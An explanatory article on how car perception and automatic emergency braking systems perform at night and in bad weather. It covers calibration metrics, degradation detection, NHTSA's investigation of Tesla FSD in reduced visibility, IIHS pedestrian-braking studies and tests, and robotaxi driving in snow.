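Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a network is from this. Researchers sort the boxes into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of boxes that are correct:

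ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

where n_m is the number of boxes in bin m and N is the number of all boxes. Suppose a detector outputs 100 boxes around people.

| Average confidence | Boxes | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 0.15 |
| 30% | 40 | 12 | 30% | 0 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. An inaccurate detector can still have a low ECE. If all its boxes had a confidence of 20% and 20% of them were correct, its ECE would be 0.

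### Missed people do not count

Suppose the images in this example contain 200 people, and each of the 57 correct boxes surrounds a different person. The detector has missed the other 143, but they don't affect the ECE, which is calculated only from the boxes the detector draws. The ECE would still be 0.09 if the images contained another 500 people and the detector missed them all.

Most detectors score many positions in the image and discard the low scores. The spot where a missed person stands may have scored 2%, but an empty stretch of road also scores 2%. A low score can mean that nobody is there or that the image is too dark to tell, and the planning software cannot distinguish the two.

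Mahin and colleagues calculated the ECE of their five day-trained detectors in each condition, at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.284 | 0.237 | 0.256 |
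| DETR | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.579 |

All three YOLO detectors are slightly better calibrated at night than in clear weather, although their mAP falls by 53% to 58%. YOLO11m has an ECE of only 0.014 on night images in which it missed about 530 of 829 people. Its confidence scores indicate fairly well whether a box is correct, but they don't show that most of the people have no box.

The YOLO figures may be too favorable even for the boxes. The standard evaluation software for these detectors keeps boxes with a confidence as low as 0.1%. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 boxes have a confidence of 1% and 1% of them are correct, while the other 100 have a confidence of 90% but only 70% are correct. The ECE is then 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, even though confidence is 20 points too high for the boxes a car would act on. Calculating ECE only for boxes above the car's confidence threshold, and publishing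 it beside the miss rate, would be more informative.

Faster R-CNN and DETR are badly calibrated even in clear weather, so darkness and snow explain only a small part of their calibration error. Developers can often correct this by rescaling the confidence scores using validation images, but a correction fitted to daytime images may not hold at night.

### Rewarding doubt in the right places

Segmentation avoids the problem of the missing box, because the network outputs a class and a confidence for every pixel, including those of a pedestrian it has mistaken for road. The uncertainty-aware score that Sakaridis and colleagues designed for ACDC uses these confidences. It rewards low confidence on pixels that ACDC's annotators marked as invalid and penalises it on all others.

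To calculate the score, they first choose a confidence threshold and treat every pixel below it as one that the network has declared invalid. If the declaration is right, the pixel is a true invalid (TI), and if the pixel was in fact identifiable, it is a false invalid (FI). The uncertainty-aware IoU of a class is then

(TP + TI) / (TP + TI + FP + FN + FI).

Suppose a stretch of road covers 100 pixels, 20 of them invalid. The network correctly labels 75 of the 80 identifiable pixels and 5 of the 20 invalid ones, and labels nothing else as road.

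| Pixels with low confidence | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80 / 100 | 0.80 |
| The 20 invalid pixels | (75 + 20) / 100 | 0.95 |
| The 20 invalid pixels and 10 correct identifiable ones | (65 + 20) / 100 | 0.85 |
| All 100 | 20 / 100 | 0.20 |

A network therefore cannot gain by being unsure of everything. Sakaridis and colleagues repeat the calculation for many thresholds between 0 and 1 and average the results. If a network's confidence is always 100%, it never falls below a threshold, so the network's score equals its ordinary IoU. Sakaridis and colleagues also test the network's own softmax confidence. For DeepLabv3+, the table adds this result to the earlier comparison between ordinary mIoU and the true invalid mask.

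| Source of confidence | Night | Snow | All conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant 100% | 59.2 | 70.5 | 70.0 |
| Softmax | 59.1 | 67.9 | 67.8 |
| True invalid mask | 67.1 | 72.0 | 73.3 |

Over all conditions, the network scores 2.2 points lower with its own confidence than with confidence fixed at 100%. Sakaridis and colleagues conclude that softmax is a poor substitute for real confidence.

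Part of this loss comes from averaging over thresholds. At a threshold of 0.9, every correct pixel with 85% confidence counts as a false invalid. The true mask avoids this penalty because it contains only zeros and ones, and rescaling the softmax confidence might improve the score too. At night, using softmax confidence barely lowers the score of DeepLabv3+, and it raises the score of the older DeepLabv2 from 45.4 to 45.9. Softmax confidence does seem to fall in some regions that are too dark to identify.

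Training a network to recognise such regions did not work much better. In 2021, Sakaridis and colleagues trained an existing method for detecting unfamiliar content on the true invalid masks. It scored 52.0 with its learned confidence, below the 53.0 it scored with constant confidence. Newer work is more encouraging. For example, the reliability map of Park and colleagues learned to give a blocked camera less weight, although it had lidar and radar data for comparison.

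Even a perfect invalid mask would not reveal most of a network's errors. With the true mask, every invalid pixel counts as correct, but the score at night is still only 67.1. The remaining 33 points, about four fifths of the original shortfall of 41, come from regions that the annotators could identify. A person may recognise the pedestrian in the dark coat even though the network does not, so a check on visibility alone would miss this error.

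### Detecting a bad image in the car

Degradation detection identifies when sensor data has become too poor to rely on, then warns the driver or stops the car. Engineers can base it on the network's confidence or on image checks that don't depend on object detection.

The simplest checks measure image quality, such as brightness, contrast, sharpness and the share of pixels at the maximum value. Low sun produces a large patch of pure white, and fog lowers contrast across the image. But an empty snowfield also has little contrast, and a country road at night is mostly black even when the camera is working. A fixed limit on these measures would produce many false alarms in winter.

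Software can check for dirt or ice on the lens by looking for patches that stay still in the image while the scene moves, or by using a trained soiling detector such as *SoilingNet*.

Disagreement between sensors is another clue. If the radar repeatedly detects an object 60 metres ahead and the camera shows nothing there, one of them is probably wrong. A car with only cameras can compare cameras whose views overlap, which may reveal a dirty lens. The comparison does not help in fog or darkness, because all the cameras miss the same pedestrian and their outputs still match.

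Once the system detects a problem, it can warn the driver, lower its speed, hand over control or stop. A driverless car has nobody to hand over to, so it must slow down or find a safe place to stop.

A warning takes time to have any effect. At 100 km/h a car covers 28 metres per second. Suppose the software takes 1 second to recognise fog and another half second to issue an alert, and the driver then takes 2 seconds to look up and brake. The car travels 97 metres in those 3.5 seconds and another 55 while braking, 152 in total. If the sequence begins only as the car enters the fog, an inattentive driver will hit any vehicle stopped within the first 150 metres. If the car braked automatically as soon as the software recognised the fog, it would stop in 83 metres, but it would also brake hard at every false alarm.

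False alarms are hard to avoid because dangerously poor visibility is rare. Suppose it occurs in 1 of every 1,000 minutes of driving. Over 100,000 minutes, a detector that catches 95% of the bad minutes and raises a false alarm in 1% of the good ones would give 95 correct warnings and 999 false ones. Drivers would soon learn to ignore it. Engineers can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but then some correct warnings come later or not at all.

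### The operational design domain

The operational design domain is the set of conditions a driving system is meant for. These can include road types, speeds, regions, hours and weather. A robotaxi company might limit its cars to the mapped streets of one city, at up to 70 km/h, and exclude heavy snow.

A car can check its location against a map and the time against a clock. To obey a limit on snow, it needs a weather report or a way to measure the snow, and reports are too coarse to capture a single squall or a patch of blowing snow. Engineers also have to define "heavy snow" by something measurable, such as visibility below 150 metres. A weather limit therefore protects people only as well as the car can detect that it has crossed the limit. Snow may also begin during a trip, so the car must still drive well enough beyond the limit to get off the highway.

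The domain also determines which benchmark scores matter. A shuttle that operates only in daylight does not need a good night score, but a car sold for use everywhere and at all hours needs good scores for night, snow and both together.

### The investigation of Tesla's system

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) detects when its cameras' view is degraded. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it constantly. Tesla developed a degradation detection system when it switched to cameras alone, and installed it in new and existing cars through a software update.

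The first stage of the investigation, PE24031, began on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a car with FSD engaged had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, on 28 November 2023, the car killed a pedestrian. Tesla submitted its report of that crash seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began work on an update to the detection system the next day.

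When the first stage closed on 18 March 2026, the count had risen to nine crashes, with one death and one injury. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so the software's confidence in that vehicle could not have warned the driver.

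Tesla analysed the nine crashes and concluded that the update might have affected three of them if it had been installed. This is a weaker claim than saying the update would have prevented those three, and it implies that the update would have made no difference to the other six. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

On the same day, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The first stage covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles, and the second covers 3,203,754, including cars from the 2025 and 2026 model years. In the document opening the second stage, NHTSA raises concerns about both the original and updated versions of the detection system and adds six recent incidents for analysis. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* notes that an engineering analysis is often the last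 step before a recall.

The nine crashes are good evidence that the detection system can fail, but they do not show how often it does. Investigators start from crashes, so they do not see when the system warned a driver in time. Tesla also described gaps in its data and labels that prevented it from consistently identifying all such crashes, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

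The crashes also don't directly show what happens in snow or darkness. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear, such as airborne obscurants or light sources. A footnote explains that windshield wipers may clear ordinary rain and headlights may clear darkness. Heavy falling snow seems to fit the definition, but the letter names only glare, fog, smoke and dust. An unlit pedestrian beyond the headlights' reach probably falls outside the definition.

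In the letter, NHTSA makes 24 requests, several of them for figures that an accuracy score leaves out. It asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, to alert the driver and to disengage, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all. It also asks for the number of correct, false and missed detections by two components called Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, and for how many of their training examples show fog, glare or dust. These questions suggest that Tesla's system consists at least partly of trained classifiers, which could miss a rare condition as an object detector does.

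NHTSA also asks what studies Tesla carried out before it changed its "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. A silent yellow message may annoy drivers less when it is a false alarm, but a driver looking away from the screen is more likely to miss it. The agency also requests all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to the limits of a system that uses only cameras.

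NHTSA also asks Tesla to explain public statements that describe an almost unlimited operational design domain. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post about its problems in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla itself posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes these statements has little reason to take over when it starts to snow.

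Tesla argues that the driver remains responsible. According to a news report republished by FIPA, a Canadian information-rights group, Tesla's position in a separate FSD investigation is that it has repeatedly told drivers the system cannot drive by itself and they must be ready to intervene at all times. Relying on drivers in this way makes timely warnings more important, because in fog or glare a driver may not realise that the cameras detect less than the driver can see.

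On an earnings call in April 2025, the company also said that its "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of performance in glare. The name suggests that the network uses the sensor's unprocessed measurements. This could preserve detail next to a bright light, but it would not remove the noise that glare adds or help much in thick fog or dust.

Tesla's broader defence is its crash statistics. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports Tesla's figures of 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, compared with 2.1 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. These figures average over all conditions and depend partly on supervising drivers, so they do not show whether the system recognises fog. In November 2026 Tesla began releasing FSD version 15 to a first group of customers. Teslarati's *Tesla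 Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reports Tesla's claims of "25x better handling of safety critical cases" and improved speed control in bad weather. Nobody outside the company appears to have verified the 25x figure, and neither claim concerns warnings to the driver.

Tesla's answers to the letter were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on the individual crashes, the driver alerts and "Radar Saves Us". In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still under way, and no recall had resulted from it.

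## What crash records, track tests and winter operation show

Researchers can estimate how many crashes a system prevents by comparing similar cars with and without it, whereas a defect investigation such as the one into FSD can't show that number. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, made this comparison for AEB that detects pedestrians. It found a clear benefit in daylight and none on unlit roads at night.

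### Cars with and without pedestrian braking

*Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) covers cars from the 2017 to 2020 model years on which pedestrian AEB was optional. Police in 18 American states recorded 1,483 pedestrian crashes involving these cars. Cars with AEB had 24.0 pedestrian crashes per 100,000 insured vehicle years (one car insured for one year), and cars without it had 41.6.

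That is a difference of 42%, but AEB often came with the more expensive versions of a model, whose buyers may drive in different places or more carefully. When Cicchino adjusted for the model, the state, the year, the headlights, and the driver's age and gender, the difference shrank to 27% (95% interval 14% to 38%). Hondas and Subarus account for 69% of the crashes and 83% of those involving cars with AEB, so the result mostly reflects those two manufacturers' cars.

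Insurance records don't show how much of a car's driving takes place in the dark. To compare lighting conditions, Cicchino used a second method, called quasi-induced exposure. It estimates how much a group of cars drives in some condition from how often other cars hit them from behind, since AEB should have little influence on that. Suppose that on unlit roads, cars with AEB hit 20 pedestrians and other drivers rear-ended them 1,000 times, while cars without AEB hit 30 pedestrians and other drivers rear-ended them 1,500 times. Both groups have 2 pedestrian crashes per 100 rear-end crashes, which gives an odds ratio of 1. AEB made no difference in this example, even though the cars with it hit fewer people. (If sudden automatic braking causes some rear-end crashes, the method makes AEB look slightly better than it is.)

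Only some states recorded all the necessary details, which left 646 pedestrian crashes and 32,050 cars hit from behind. In the table, an odds ratio of 0.68 means AEB reduced the odds of a pedestrian crash by 32%.

| Lighting | Share of the 646 crashes | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daylight | 59% | 0.68 | 0.51 to 0.91 |
| Dawn, dusk, or darkness with street lighting | 30% | 0.67 | 0.44 to 1.01 |
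| Darkness without street lighting | 11% | 1.32 | 0.75 to 2.33 |

### What "no difference" can establish

IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) summarises the last row as no difference in crash risk. But the row includes only about 71 crashes, and its interval runs from a 25% reduction to more than a doubling, so the study doesn't show that AEB is useless on dark roads. Cicchino would have needed at least six times as many crashes in that row to distinguish a 20% reduction from no effect.

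There is better evidence that AEB works less well on dark roads than in daylight. If lighting made no difference to AEB, a gap this large between the first and last rows would appear by chance about 3% of the time. Cicchino also tested two other characteristics, speed limits and turning, which makes a chance finding somewhat more likely. But she had good reason to expect this result, because earlier track tests had found the same weakness.

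Darkness may not be the only cause. Unlit roads tend to be fast, and Cicchino also found no benefit from AEB on roads with limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning. She adjusted for the speed limit but did not know how fast the cars were going. When she left out crashes that happened in unlit darkness, on these fast roads or while the car was turning, AEB reduced pedestrian crashes by 49%.

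AEB's benefit on lit roads at night is also uncertain. More than 70% of the crashed cars with AEB also had high beam assist, which switches the high beams on when no other vehicle is near, while most of the crashed cars without AEB lacked it. High beam assist may therefore explain part of the 33% reduction at dawn, at dusk and under street lights, though not the reduction in daylight.

The overall 27% is an average weighted towards easier conditions, like the 96% recall of the invented detector that missed half of the pedestrians on snowy nights. In their *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022), IIHS and HLDI, its sister organisation for insurance data, asked NHTSA to require AEB that works in the dark. According to the petition, 14% of all pedestrian crashes in 2020 and 36% of the fatal ones happened in unlit darkness. If AEB prevents 32% of crashes everywhere else and none in unlit darkness, it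 prevents 0.86 × 32 ≈ 28% of all pedestrian crashes but only 0.64 × 32 ≈ 20% of the fatal ones.

Cicchino's data included too few deaths to check this directly. For serious and fatal injuries together, her two methods gave reductions of 21% and 3%, neither clearly different from zero. When she excluded crashes in the dark on unlit roads, the estimates rose to 33% and 30%, but their confidence intervals still included zero.

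Estimates from other crash data vary. HLDI found 35% fewer pedestrian injury claims for Subarus with AEB, while studies of General Motors and Toyota cars found reductions of 14% and 16% that could be due to chance. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Swedish Study Found Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Systems Reduced Crash Risk* (2024) estimates a reduction of only 8% for pedestrian detection in Sweden and 21% for bicyclist detection.

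### IIHS's night test

IIHS responded to Cicchino's findings by developing a night test. In a trial with eight small SUVs, seven generally earned the top rating by day, the second-highest at night with high beams, and the third-highest with low beams. The eighth, a Volkswagen Taos that used only radar, did about as well in the dark as by day, but its daytime result was the worst of the group. The two best cars at night combined a camera with radar, though three others with both did no better than the two camera-only cars.

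IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) describes the official version. A car drives at 12 and 25 mph toward an adult dummy crossing the road, and at 25 and 37 mph toward one walking along the edge of the lane. The pavement is dry, and the surrounding light stays below 1 lux, about as bright as a full moon. IIHS runs each scenario at each speed five times with low beams and five times with high beams, and scores the average reduction in speed.

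Of the first 23 vehicles tested at night, 4 earned the top rating of superior, 7 earned advanced, 8 earned basic and 4 received no credit. Only the Nissan Pathfinder avoided the dummy in both scenarios at every speed with both low and high beams. In the daytime test, 19 of the same 23 vehicles had earned superior or advanced.

These speeds are easier for a camera than those in the earlier night example. The next table uses the same illustrative camera, dark coat, half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s².

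| Speed | Stopping distance | Height of the pedestrian at that distance | Electrons per pixel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 14 m | 118 pixels | 271 |
| 37 mph (60 km/h) | 28 m | 60 pixels | 71 |
| 62 mph (100 km/h) | 69 m | 25 pixels | 12 |

When the car must start reacting, its camera receives more than 20 times as much light per pixel at 25 mph as at 62 mph. A failure at 25 mph is therefore probably due more to software, exposure or headlight aim than to too little light. Passing at 25 mph is also weak evidence that the system will work on faster roads.

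Results seem to have improved since 2022. IIHS merged its day and night tests in 2024. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla Cybertruck, Volkswagen ID Buzz, Ford F-150 Lightning, And More New EVs*, the only daytime scenario left is a child running out from behind a parked car, and all the electric vehicles in the article were rated good or acceptable, the two highest ratings. Starting with the 2026 awards, IIHS requires a good pedestrian rating for its highest award. By March, 45 models had qualified, some costing less than $30,000 (IIHS, 2026).

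The Ford Explorer and two versions of the Volkswagen Atlas had earned only a basic night rating in 2022. In 2026, all three won the lower award, which requires at least an acceptable pedestrian rating. The old and new ratings use different scales and scenarios, so we can't calculate exactly how much night performance improved. Award lists also leave out models that failed for other reasons, such as poor protection in the back seat.

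### Reflective clothing

In IIHS's standard test, the dummy wears a black shirt and blue trousers. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) varied the clothing, driving three 2023 SUVs at 40 km/h toward a dummy crossing the road in black, in white, in black with a reflective jacket, or in black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. Light towers provided 0, 10 or 20 lux at the crossing.

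The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%. The CR-V and CX-5 did not slow at all when the dummy wore reflective strips. Smith (2025), in *High-Visibility Clothes Are 'Invisible' to Autobrake Systems, Says IIHS*, quotes Kidd's explanation that strips on moving limbs help human drivers recognise a person but "probably confounded" the systems' sensors. Such strips may be rare in training images, which would make the failure an example of domain shift. They may also overexpose parts of the image and make the dark body between them harder to detect.

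More light did not reliably help either. With the dummy in black and no street lighting, the CX-5 slowed by 30% with low beams and 68% with high beams. Street lighting improved this result, but its effect was inconsistent across clothing and cars. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the hardware may be insufficient or the detection algorithms too brittle.

Carrier Management (2025) reports that the CR-V had an advanced night rating, the second highest. Yet with low beams and no street lighting, it did not slow for the dummy in black. The rating combines results from two scenarios, several speeds and both low and high beams, so a car can earn it while failing completely under one combination of these conditions.

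These are only three cars, but night tests by the German motoring club ADAC found a similar problem in six others, as Fakti.bg's *ADAC* reported in October 2026. ADAC first found a speed at which each car could still avoid a dummy without warning clothing, then repeated the test at that speed with the dummy in other clothes. All six cars stopped for an adult in a simple warning vest, but almost all braked too late or not at all for one in reflective workwear like that of construction workers and police. The cars also recognised a child in dark clothing, but only the Mercedes CLA reliably did so when the child wore reflective clothing and a school backpack.

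If ADAC set the speed close to each car's limit, a short delay in detection was enough to cause a collision. The method is therefore good at showing that clothing matters, but it may overstate how often a car would hit someone at lower speeds. ADAC attributes the problem mainly to how the software classifies people and believes updates could fix many of the cars. It still recommends reflective clothing, because being visible to human drivers outweighs the risk of a late automatic reaction.

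### Passing the test and preventing crashes

A track test measures whether the whole car, including its headlights, tracker and brakes, stops for a person, which a dataset score does not. The test therefore counts encounters instead of frames.

But IIHS's night test has only 40 runs, all with a dummy in the same clothes on a dry track. By the upper-bound rule, a car that avoids the dummy in all 40 could still hit it in 7% of such runs, even if the runs are independent. The car could do much worse on a wet road with oncoming headlights.

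Manufacturers also know the scenarios in advance. They can improve a score by making the system better at detecting people in general, or by tuning it for that dummy at those speeds. They have tuned narrowly for an IIHS crash test before. After IIHS began testing how well cars protect the driver when only a corner of the front hits a barrier, manufacturers strengthened the driver's side but not always the passenger's. IIHS added a passenger-side test in 2017.

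Even so, tests do lead to improvements. *Automakers Respond Quickly to New IIHS Front Crash-Prevention Test* reports that 3 of 10 small SUVs passed when IIHS began a new test of braking for other vehicles. Less than a year later, 22 of 30 vehicles passed. By contrast, IIHS had not tested commercial vehicles before the ratings reported in Jalopnik's *IIHS Launches New Attack In War To Make Heavy-Duty Trucks*. Two of the vans received a poor pedestrian rating, and two other vans and two heavy pickups received a marginal one. The lack of earlier testing is a plausible reason, though buyers of work vehicles may also care less about crash-prevention features.

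IIHS (2025) acknowledges that the value of a good pedestrian AEB rating over a poor one in preventing crashes "has yet to be established." For headlights, by contrast, it has found that vehicles with good visibility ratings have 23% fewer pedestrian crashes at night than those with poor ones. A similar study of pedestrian AEB would show whether the improvement on the track carried over to the road, but it would need enough crashes on dark roads involving cars built since 2022.

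### The American rule and its deadline

IIHS can only encourage manufacturers to improve. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which NHTSA issued in May 2024, would require all new cars and light trucks in the United States to have AEB that detects pedestrians in daylight and darkness. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the agency estimated the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. The main industry association asked NHTSA to reconsider, then sued in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the next month at the government's request.

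SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* reports that the brakes must engage automatically for a pedestrian at 6.2 to 45.3 mph and that the car must avoid a collision in the standard tests. The no-collision requirement is stricter than IIHS's scoring, which gives credit for slowing down. Three of the four vehicles rated superior in 2022 still hit the dummy at 37 mph.

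It makes sense to credit a car for slowing down, because impact speed strongly affects injuries. Cicchino cites estimates that a pedestrian's risk of severe injury is 75% at 41 mph and 50% at 33 mph. By those estimates, braking from 41 to 33 mph before impact makes a severe injury a third less likely, but the car would still fail a test that allows no contact. The advantage of a no-contact rule is that a car that brakes weakly or late is less likely to pass.

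On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency based the proposal on preliminary tests in which 2025 models had difficulty at high speeds and in low light. Jacob's *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031* (2026) points out that the 2029 deadline remains in force unless NHTSA completes the change. Some reports nonetheless treat the delay as final.

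Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. The 45 award winners partly support that view, since they include inexpensive cars that brake well for pedestrians in the dark. But the rule applies to every new light vehicle, and those that won no award may be much worse. NHTSA is concerned, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*, that manufacturers may be unable to certify some vehicles and therefore unable to sell them.

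False alarms make the rule harder to meet, because a lower confidence threshold would make the car brake unnecessarily more often. Truck drivers told federal regulators that the shadow of an overpass had triggered automatic braking. FMVSS 127 therefore also includes tests to limit false activations.

The presence of AEB on a car is weak evidence of how well the system works at night. In December 2026, IIHS confirmed that all 20 manufacturers in a 2016 voluntary agreement had equipped nearly all their light vehicles with AEB. A system could qualify by reducing speed by 10 mph in a single test at 12 or 25 mph, according to ClubAlfa's *Stellantis crosses the finish line as heavy-duty trucks finally get standard AEB*.

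Euro NCAP, Europe's main consumer test programme, also tests cars at night, and ADAC modelled its method on those tests. But neither Euro NCAP's protocols nor European law requires cars to recognise people in reflective clothing.

### Driverless cars in snow

None of these braking tests involve snow. Robotaxi companies are now extending their service to cities with real winters, so their records could eventually provide evidence that the tests lack. What a mile in snow shows depends on who was driving and whether the company chose to operate:

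- With a human at the wheel, the car may avoid a crash because the human took over, so a crash-free mile is only partly the system's achievement.
- Without a human at the wheel, the crash record reflects the system itself, together with any help from remote staff.
- If the company suspends service in heavy snow, its cars have no crashes there, but this says nothing about how well they can drive in it.

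Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) reports tens of thousands of miles of driving in snow in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. Waymo says that its cars combine cameras, radar and lidar, that heaters and a cleaning system keep the sensors clear, and that the software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and ordinary road surface. When a car detects low traction, it adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking. Waymo tests these abilities on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation.

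The approach addresses several of the problems that snow causes. Slowing down is particularly useful. On the slippery road in the earlier night example, slowing from 100 km/h to 40 km/h cuts the stopping distance from about 145 metres to 27.

But these are the company's own claims, and they include no crash rates, detection rates or breakdown of the snow miles by who was driving. The mileage is also small. At the average American rate of reported crashes that Kalra and Paddock use, about 1.9 per million miles, a human driver would have only a 9% chance of a crash in 50,000 miles, so driving that far without one would be very little evidence of safety.

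In October 2025, Waymo listed Denver, Detroit and Washington among its growing operations in snowy cities. It promised "clear guidelines about when our vehicles will operate based on local conditions", which would allow it to suspend service during some snowfalls.

Tesla's cars have since joined Waymo's in Detroit, according to WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026), a local radio report from November. The report does not specify whether either company's cars had a human at the wheel. Tesla relies on cameras alone, so researchers could compare the two approaches in the same storms. That would be informative only if both companies published their driverless miles, crashes and suspended hours by weather. Even then, differences in software, routes and speed could matter as much as the sensors.

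### What to compare with human drivers

Humans also drive worse in the dark. In Cicchino's data, the odds that a crash involved a pedestrian rather than a car hit from behind were 6.4 times as high in unlit darkness as in daylight. Empty roads at night have fewer rear-end crashes, which raises this figure, and fewer people walking, which lowers it, so it doesn't measure crash rates per mile. Cars with good headlights have a lower rate of night crashes, which is further evidence that humans, too, hit people because they see them too late.

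A growing share of pedestrian crashes may also be happening at night. In the area covered by *The Impact of Streetlight Placement on Trends and Disparities*, the share that occurred between sunset and sunrise rose from 37.6% in 2016 to 45.1% in 2023.

Cicchino made the fair comparison for AEB, between drivers with and without the system in the same lighting. AEB can be worth having even if it detects fewer people than an alert human, because it acts when the human has failed to brake. A robotaxi replaces the driver, so it has to be compared with human drivers on the same streets, at the same hours and in the same weather.

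Crash rates for robotaxis and human drivers should be compared in the same weather. Suppose human drivers in a city have 2 crashes per million miles on clear roads and 6 in snow, and 10% of their miles are in snow. Their average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4 crashes per million miles. A robotaxi fleet that is exactly as safe as humans on clear roads and stops operating in snow has a rate of 2.0. It appears to be 17% safer, although its cars drive no better. If its customers make their snowy trips in other cars, the city's streets would not be 17% safer either.

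Researchers must also count crashes the same way for robotaxis and human drivers. Police reports miss many minor crashes, so comparing them with the log of a company that records every contact would make the company look worse than human drivers. The comparison should preferably use human drivers in recent cars with automatic emergency braking and good headlights, since those are the cars a new robotaxi competes with.

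Such a comparison needs many more miles in snow than Waymo reported in 2025. Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 1.6 million miles without a reported crash is based on the average human crash rate. If snow doubles that rate, 800,000 miles in snow are enough. Two hundred driverless cars that each drive 100 miles a day on 30 snowy days would cover 600,000 miles per winter, so they could reach 800,000 in their second winter if they had no crashes. They would need more than three winters to make the comparison for injuries and more than 200 winters for deaths.
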